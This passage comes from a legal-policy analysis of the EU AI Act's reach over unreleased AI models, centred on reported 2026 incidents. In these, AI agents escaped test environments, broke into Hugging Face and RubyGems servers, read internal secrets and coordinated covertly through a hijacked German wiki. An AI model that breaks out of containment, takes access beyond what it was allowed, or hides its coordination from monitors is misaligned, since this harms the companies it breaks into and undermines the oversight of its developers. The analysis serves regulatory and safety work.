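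- **A German wiki, spring.** OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to each other. The same three researchers and a fourth author published the case in early September, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters.
- **GitHub, July.** On 20 July, OpenAI described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software platform GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).
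- **Anthropic, summer.** By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.
- **Google, September.** On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the model believed the credentials it was guessing were within the scope of the test.

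Outsiders uncovered the wiki case and OpenAI's part in the RubyGems case. This is a problem for any reporting duty, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the public can't easily tell whether the company noticed.

### Were the Hugging Face models on the EU market?

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched earlier in July, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, describes Sol as a released product available in Europe, so its provider has to report serious incidents.

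Neither source gives the day Sol became available in the EU. If it was before the break-in, OpenAI was already Sol's provider when the incident happened. If it was a few days later, OpenAI had most likely become the provider by 20 July, when it learned that its models were responsible. The duty to report probably applied in either case, because recital 115 includes incidents caused by a model's development.

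The other model was never on sale. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, describes it as a research model "not intended for public use" that only a small number of staff used for internal research. This model did most of the damage. Sol's agents also took part and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI could therefore argue that it had to report only Sol's smaller part. That argument would be weak, because Article 3(49) includes harm that a system indirectly leads to, and the agents had been sharing what they found. It would also be hard to describe Sol's part usefully without describing the rest.

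The internal model's status is harder to determine. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in Lawfare, Eliška Andrš (2026) starts from OpenAI's finding that the internal model had "the broadest confirmed role" and argues that models companies never release may still fall under the Act. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, which they often do inside the companies.

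The Act could cover the internal model in two ways. The more promising one is the Commission's rule that everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model. OpenAI says it started *reinforcement learning* on several new research models in May and June. This training normally follows pre-training, so the internal model was presumably built on an earlier run. If a model on sale in the EU also came from that run, the Commission would treat the internal model as a version of it, and OpenAI would have had to meet all the duties in Chapter V for both.

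OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol, which is consistent with a shared origin but doesn't prove it. The AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI whether the two models share an origin, because the answer affects which duties OpenAI has. The answer could also help OpenAI if it meant that the internal model got the extra time to comply that an older model gets.

Internal use is a weaker basis for applying the Act. If any of the few staff who used the model worked in the EU, the Commission could cite recital 97 and argue that OpenAI had put a system containing the model into service there. OpenAI would reply that the model was itself the subject of the research, and Article 3(63) excludes such models.

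In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion from Andrš. Küsters finds that the incident "likely falls outside" the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before market placement and Article 55(1)(c) applies to models on the market. This is probably right for the internal model alone. But Küsters attributes the incident to one unreleased model and doesn't discuss Sol, which OpenAI had named in its first public statement, and taking Sol into account would probably change the result.

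A later Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This seems the best overall view of the case. OpenAI ran a released model in the same evaluation partly by chance, and a company that tested only unreleased models could have an equally serious incident with no clear duty to report it.

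### Was the testing exempt?

The exclusion for pre-market testing in Article 2(8) gives OpenAI little protection in Sol's case, because it ends when a company places the model on the market. From then on, Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to carry out adversarial testing. It would be strange if the Act required a provider to run such tests but did not cover what happened during them.

The exclusion is a serious obstacle to applying the Act to the internal model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. But an anonymous Commission official said that, although the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, as happened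 with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. These statements come from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks incidents with AI agents.

The official makes two claims, which are not equally strong. One is that the exclusion stops applying when a model escapes. Article 2(8) covers "research, testing or development activity", and breaking into another company's servers is not obviously any of these, even if it happens during a test. The article's exception for real-world testing adds little support, because OpenAI had planned an isolated test, not a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

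The other claim, that impact on the EU market then makes the Act enforceable, is much more doubtful for a model that has never been on sale. Even without the exclusion, the company would have duties for the model only if it had placed the model on the EU market, and harm in Europe doesn't count as placing it there.

An escape is also very hard to describe as a supply. OpenAI did not make its internal model available to Hugging Face in the course of a commercial activity, and Hugging Face did not want it. Scannell makes a similar point about systems, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development. Other EU product law seems to support him. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against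 the manufacturer's will. Gori also asked whether that should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to prevent the escape.

The official's rule works much better for a model already on the market, such as Sol, because the company is then undoubtedly a provider and the only question is whether the test was exempt. It would also work for an internal version of such a model. The Commission may have had one of these cases in mind, although the official's comparison with a virus doesn't depend on whether anyone sells the model.

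The Commission's public statements are not entirely consistent either. In September it told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. That includes the testing phase, during which, according to the anonymous official, the Commission would not enforce the Act. Both statements can be true if providers have duties during testing but the Commission chooses not to enforce them until something goes wrong. In that case, the official was describing a policy, which the Commission could change without a change in the law.

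### Was the harm serious enough?

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, The Next Web reports. OpenAI (2026) adds that its models also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. Euronews reports that the incident affected customers in the EU. Whether it meets the definition in Article 3(49) depends on the kind of harm considered.

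Nobody died or was injured. EU law treats some cloud and data-centre services as critical infrastructure, but a disruption counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face contained this one.

**Harm to property** is more arguable. Copying code doesn't take it away from its owner, but Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems, and the copied code was private and presumably valuable. The Act sets no monetary threshold for "serious" harm.

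The argument from fundamental rights depends on what was in the data. OpenAI refers to "limited private data". If that included personal data about people in the EU, taking it may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If the data was only test answers and code, the argument fails.

So the incident probably met the definition, but OpenAI could have contested this. The question is much easier for signatories of the code, because its five-day category almost explicitly covers a cyberattack on another company.

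OpenAI seems to have met that deadline. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so an initial report was due by 25 July. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official saying that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, which in OpenAI's case was by 21 July. The AI Office might ask whether the reporting period should have started in May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet. That would be unfair for the Hugging Face breach, since the agents did not enter its systems until July, but what staff saw in May does raise a good question about how OpenAI was managing the risk.

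A report doesn't prove that OpenAI had to file one. Under the code's safety chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company may well rather report a doubtful case than argue about it later.

### Can the Commission act on events before August?

The incidents at RubyGems, the German wiki and Hugging Face all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had already applied for a year.

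The AI Office can probably ask about the July events lawfully, because the EU courts generally apply new procedural rules immediately, even to past events, and the duties already existed. The July events are also relevant to whether OpenAI protects its products properly now. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If that infrastructure also held the weights of a model on sale in the EU, the AI Office can ask about the breach under Article 55(1)(d), whichever model broke in.

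Fines are more difficult, because a fine for what happened in July alone would be vulnerable in court. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and in July there was no fine for breaching Chapter V. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 competition case, the Court of Justice let the Commission apply a stricter method of calculating fines to earlier conduct, because companies could have foreseen the change. The Commission could argue that OpenAI had likewise known the starting date of Article 101 since 2024. But the Commission already had the power to fine when the companies in the 2005 case broke the rules, and it had no such power in July.

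The Commission could, however, fine a provider for a breach of the Act that continued after 2 August. If OpenAI had a duty to report an incident from May and still hadn't done so in September, the Commission could fine it for the weeks since 2 August. It could also fine a provider that left weak safeguards in place. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not extend the safeguards on its deployed models to all of its internal evaluations, and says that it has since added monitoring and stricter isolation. The Commission would have to show that those safeguards were still inadequate in August or later, and that they concerned a model covered by the Act.

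### The wiki and RubyGems

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki incident. Both outlets refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so they may have taken it to be about different incidents.

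If OpenAI did file a report, it may not have been required to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the wiki fits none of the four harms in Article 3(49) well. Nobody was hurt, infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is far from serious harm to property. The code's deadlines don't fit either, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage.

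Hennis also points out that the code refers to "near misses", a term the Act doesn't use. Signatories don't have to report near misses to the AI Office as incidents. But they promise to use information about them when identifying risks, and to reassess their safety framework or update a Model Report if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The wiki could count as a near miss, since agents that can secretly coordinate on a public website might do something worse with the same ability, as they did at Hugging Face two months later.

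Hennis argues that OpenAI could have caught the episode by monitoring public forums for patterns of use, a method that the code lists. That may be true, but the code lists it as an optional part of *post-market* monitoring. If the agents ran on a model still in training, a signatory could say that the measure did not apply yet.

The RubyGems case did more visible damage. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report.

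Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act required, which goes further than the spokesperson's reported words. A four-day suspension of registrations is a reversible disruption, so the duty to report would depend on whether the clean-up cost amounted to serious harm to property or whether the agents obtained personal data. It would also depend on which model was involved and whether it was on the EU market.

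Whether OpenAI was late depends on when it found out about the attack. According to Willison, either OpenAI couldn't identify the attack in its own logs, even after the later incidents, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. Under the code, the reporting period would not have started if OpenAI didn't know, but it could have ended months earlier if it did.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly, since it reported only what seems to be its worst incident. If the Reuters account of the wiki is correct, OpenAI reported an incident that did less harm than the one at RubyGems, and Euractiv's inference fails. OpenAI may instead have reported whatever the press was already writing about, but there is too little evidence to say.

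### How the Commission responded

The Commission began with informal contacts. On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, officials said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In late August, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen warned that some models had escaped their test environments, according to the OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026).

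After confirming the wiki incident, OpenAI called for better standards and said there was not yet "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning models behaving in ways their developers did not intend (Euronews (2026)). It published an internal reporting framework on 16 September. The Commission told Euractiv it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

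On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three break-ins. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. In August, the Commission had not disclosed whether either company had received one of its first formal requests, so this was the first report that informal contact with them had not been enough.

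Virkkunen did not name the two companies when she mentioned the requests in Dublin that day. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she had given more detail to the scientific panel on 9 October. Among other things, the requests cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Asking about these environments is a sensible way around the legal problem, because a provider has to manage the risk of losing control of a model it sells in the EU, and its answer will also cover any unreleased models it tests in the same environment.

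According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, that many incidents may go unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

It is less clear what the Commission could order if it found a breach. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, require mitigation and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". That wording excludes OpenAI's internal model, which the company has in any case deactivated and encrypted. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a similar problem even for products, because a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another.

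Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the safety problems. The Commission could probably request such a restriction under Article 93 for a model on sale in the EU. For a model that only the developer's researchers use, it would most likely need the developer to agree.

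## Which legal changes would cover unreleased models, and what speaks against them?

Only new legislation could oblige all developers of systemic-risk models to assess, secure and report on models they never supply in the EU. The Commission could act faster by revising its guidelines or having the code updated, but guidelines can't extend the Act, and the code commits only its signatories. As of early December 2026, no EU institution or member state appears to have formally proposed extending the Act to unreleased models.

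### Revised guidelines

The Commission can revise its guidelines on its own. Before publishing the first version, it consulted on questions including "which actions constitute a placing on the market", according to EU Reporter's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*. The consultation opened in April 2025 and the guidelines followed on 18 July, so a revision might take three or four months.

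A new version could state that a systemic-risk model counts as placed on the market once the developer's staff in the EU use it for ordinary work, even if that work is inessential. This would match the Commission's questions and answers. The new version could also define "essential" and specify when the research exclusion in Article 3(63) ends.

Meta, which hasn't signed the code, would then know as well as Google does what to expect from the Commission. But the guidelines wouldn't bind either company, and a court could still decide that recital 97 doesn't justify reading the articles so broadly. The guidelines also couldn't cover a model used only in San Francisco, because Article 3(9) requires a supply "on the Union market".

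If Andrš is right that the Act may already cover models that companies keep in-house, clarifying the Act would be enough in some cases. A court judgment would settle the point with more authority, but it could come only after the Commission had brought a case and a company had challenged it.

### An updated code

Experts took about nine months to write the first code, from autumn 2024 to July 2025. An update limited to unreleased models should be quicker, if the signatories want it.

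The most useful addition to the code would be an earlier deadline. Signatories could commit to finishing the full risk assessment before their staff rely on a model, and to sending the AI Office a short report at that point instead of on release day. The current text also leaves open whether the commitments on security and incidents cover models that a company never intends to sell, and the code could state that they do.

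Because the promises are voluntary, they could cover a model wherever the company uses it. But signatories can decline the new version, and some might do so if it is stricter.

### A separate channel for incidents in testing

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from pre-market evaluations, whether through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. The EU's 2010 regulation on air accidents requires anyone involved who knows of an accident to notify the investigators, who work to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. This duty applies whether or not the aircraft was on sale.

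An equivalent body for AI would receive reports of escapes and break-ins during testing, study the logs and publish the lessons. It should probably be separate from the officials who impose fines, since companies will be more candid with investigators who can't punish them. The country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates the crash. An EU body could likewise investigate any attack on servers in the EU, wherever the model ran.

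The AI Office could open a voluntary channel within months, but a compulsory one for models outside the Act would need legislation, because Article 55 applies only to providers and guidance can't change that.

The comparison is imperfect because a plane crash is hard to miss. Küsters recounts that OpenAI's monitoring system didn't detect the agents' coordination, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. A duty to report would therefore achieve little without a duty to monitor tests.

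### An amendment to the Act

The smallest useful amendment would add "putting into service" to the events that trigger the duties for models. This would require changing Article 2(1)(a) and the definitions in Articles 3(3), 3(11) and 3(63). The duties would then clearly apply once staff in Dublin used the model for their work, without relying on recital 97.

To cover use in San Francisco, a duty would have to depend on who developed the model instead of whether it is supplied in the EU. For example, the EU could require any company that sells a systemic-risk model in the EU to also assess and secure its other models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, predicts that a "quasi-provider" category may emerge, with duties during training and evaluation.

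The Commission would have to propose the amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it. The original Act took from 2021 to July 2024 (European Parliament, *AI Act* (2025)). The July 2026 amendment was much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the Parliament approved it in mid-June (European Parliament, *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

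But that amendment mostly gave companies relief, and the legislature had to finish before the rules on high-risk systems took effect in August. New duties for the largest AI companies would have more opponents and no such deadline, so two years is a more realistic guess.

| Change | Who can make it | Likely time | Binds companies outside the code? | Could cover use only in San Francisco? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
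| Revised guidelines | Commission | 3–4 months | No, but they guide enforcement against all companies | No |
| Updated code | Experts and the AI Office, with companies' consent | Under a year | No | Yes |
| Voluntary incident channel | AI Office | Months | No | Yes |
| Compulsory incident channel | Parliament and Council | About two years | Yes | Yes, at least for attacks on EU servers |
| Amendment to Articles 2 and 3 | Parliament and Council | About two years | Yes | Only with a trigger other than supply or use in the EU |

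### How California covers internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, expressly covers internal use. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, whether or not they sell anything. The duties on internal use apply to large developers, meaning those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

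A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally".

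A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The information goes to different readers:

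- The public gets the framework, which the company reviews at least once a year. It also gets a transparency report whenever the company releases a new model, with a summary of the risk assessments.
- California's Office of Emergency Services gets a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.
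- The same office gets reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and its reporting form asks whether internal use was involved. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Under nearly every reading of the EU Act, the developer of the coding agent that only engineers in San Francisco use has no obligations for the model. Under SB 53, if the model is large enough, the company's published framework has to address this use, and the state receives a summary of any assessment of the risks. These requirements don't depend on whether the work is "essential" or where the servers are.

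SB 53 is weaker than the EU Act in other ways. The law lets the company choose its own risk thresholds and methods, and gives the state no power to demand access to the model or stop its internal use. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it would probably be breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

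SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, would count only if the model had deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Copying SB 53 would therefore help a lot with internal use but do little to close the reporting gap that worries Küsters.

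### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper find that its provisions on internal use, including the confidential quarterly summaries, are nearly identical to those in SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, less than SB 53 does, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

According to Huxiu, Illinois's SB 315 names "development" as a trigger, but its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment, and it controls what happens inside companies indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits, which start in 2028. The audits could let outsiders regularly check what a company says about its internal models.

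### What European officials can read

The AI Office can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, like anyone else, though companies may redact trade secrets and security details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that under the EU Act, by contrast, comparable disclosures go directly to regulators.

The AI Office cannot see the summaries on internal use, because SB 53 limits access to state personnel with "a specific need to know" and exempts the summaries from California's public-records law. SB 53 lets California share incident reports and employees' reports only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From 2027 California will also produce an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so European officials are unlikely to learn much from it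 about a particular company.

It would be easier to go through the developer. SB 53 does not stop a company from sending the AI Office the same summary it sends to California, and an updated code could ask signatories to do so. This would take them very little extra work because the summary already exists.

### The objections

Companies are likely to resist wider coverage. The trade group TechNet and others opposed an earlier draft of California's SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

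**Covering unreleased models would discourage research.** The legislature deliberately left research out of the Act. A lab may train hundreds of experimental versions a year, and requiring a public training summary for each would be unreasonable. Researchers might also avoid useful experiments, such as training a model to misbehave on purpose, if they had to report every alarming result to a regulator.

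This objection is convincing against applying all of Chapter V from the first day of training, but much weaker against a few duties that start when a company relies on a model for ordinary work. Nearly all universities would fall below the compute threshold, and the exemption for purely scientific models could stay. The EU would still need a clearer criterion than California's SB 53, which doesn't define "extensively".

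**Covering unreleased models would claim authority over conduct outside the EU.** If an American company's staff use its model in California, it is hard to see why the EU should have a say. If the EU did regulate such use, it would have little ground to object when the US or China did the same to Mistral. The Act also rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, which is a poor legal basis for regulating a model with no connection to that market.

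The best reply to this objection is that the EU can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. Foreign factories that export medicines to Europe already have to meet EU manufacturing standards. But those standards concern medicine that Europeans will take, so the comparison works best for internal models that train, test or guard a model on sale in the EU. The objection still largely holds for internal models unrelated to those on sale. The realistic way to cover developers with no EU business is an agreement with their home governments.

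**Companies would keep models and staff out of Europe.** If the duties depend on use in the EU, a company can avoid them by withdrawing its European staff's access. Europe would then lose skilled work without becoming any safer. The Commission's current reading already creates this incentive, and adding "putting into service" for models would strengthen it by removing the legal doubt.

A duty on every company that sells systemic-risk models in the EU would avoid the problem, because it would apply wherever the company's engineers worked. It would also make selling in the EU more expensive, so a developer might delay a launch or leave the EU market. The largest companies seem unlikely to do either, and several of them, as Pistillo notes, already have safety policies under which they test models for the ability to automate AI research.

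**Reporting on unreleased models would put trade secrets at risk.** Details of a model's abilities and training would be valuable to a competitor, and a regulator's files would be one more place hackers could steal them from.

California reduces this risk by asking only for a summary and keeping it out of public records. The EU's protection is less absolute. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential, but the EU's general rules on access to documents protect commercial interests only when there is no overriding public interest in disclosure. A specific exemption for reports on internal models would address most of this objection, but not the risk of hacking.

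**It would overload a small office.** The AI Office has only a few dozen people working on AI safety, and work on internal models would leave them less time for the models that Europeans use. They could manage to read the reports, since ten developers sending quarterly summaries would produce 40 documents a year, but checking them is much harder. Audits like those in Illinois would move some of that work outside the office. Without such audits or more staff, the EU might collect assurances that nobody could verify, and the public might wrongly believe that these models were being supervised.

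### What EU institutions had proposed by December 2026

Mayer Brown's list of changes in the July 2026 amendment includes none that concern unreleased models. Some critics wanted the amendment to reduce burdens further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and considers the Act overregulation. A proposal to widen the Act would face this kind of opposition.

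After the summer's incidents, the Commission turned to diplomacy and enforcement. Uuk reports that it is seeking global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The open letter to EU leaders, which two members of the European Parliament joined, calls for full enforcement and an international Technology Stability Board, an idea from Canada. According to Uuk's summary, the letter doesn't ask to change the Act's scope.

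The closest legislative debate is about liability. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei about renewed calls for such rules, including responsibility for harm during testing. The Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving them, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Liability rules could help the victim of an escaped model get compensation, but they wouldn't by themselves require a developer to assess the model or report on it beforehand.

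A test case may come before any reform. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission decided that the incidents were such a failure and either company challenged the decision, the EU courts could rule on how far the exemption goes.
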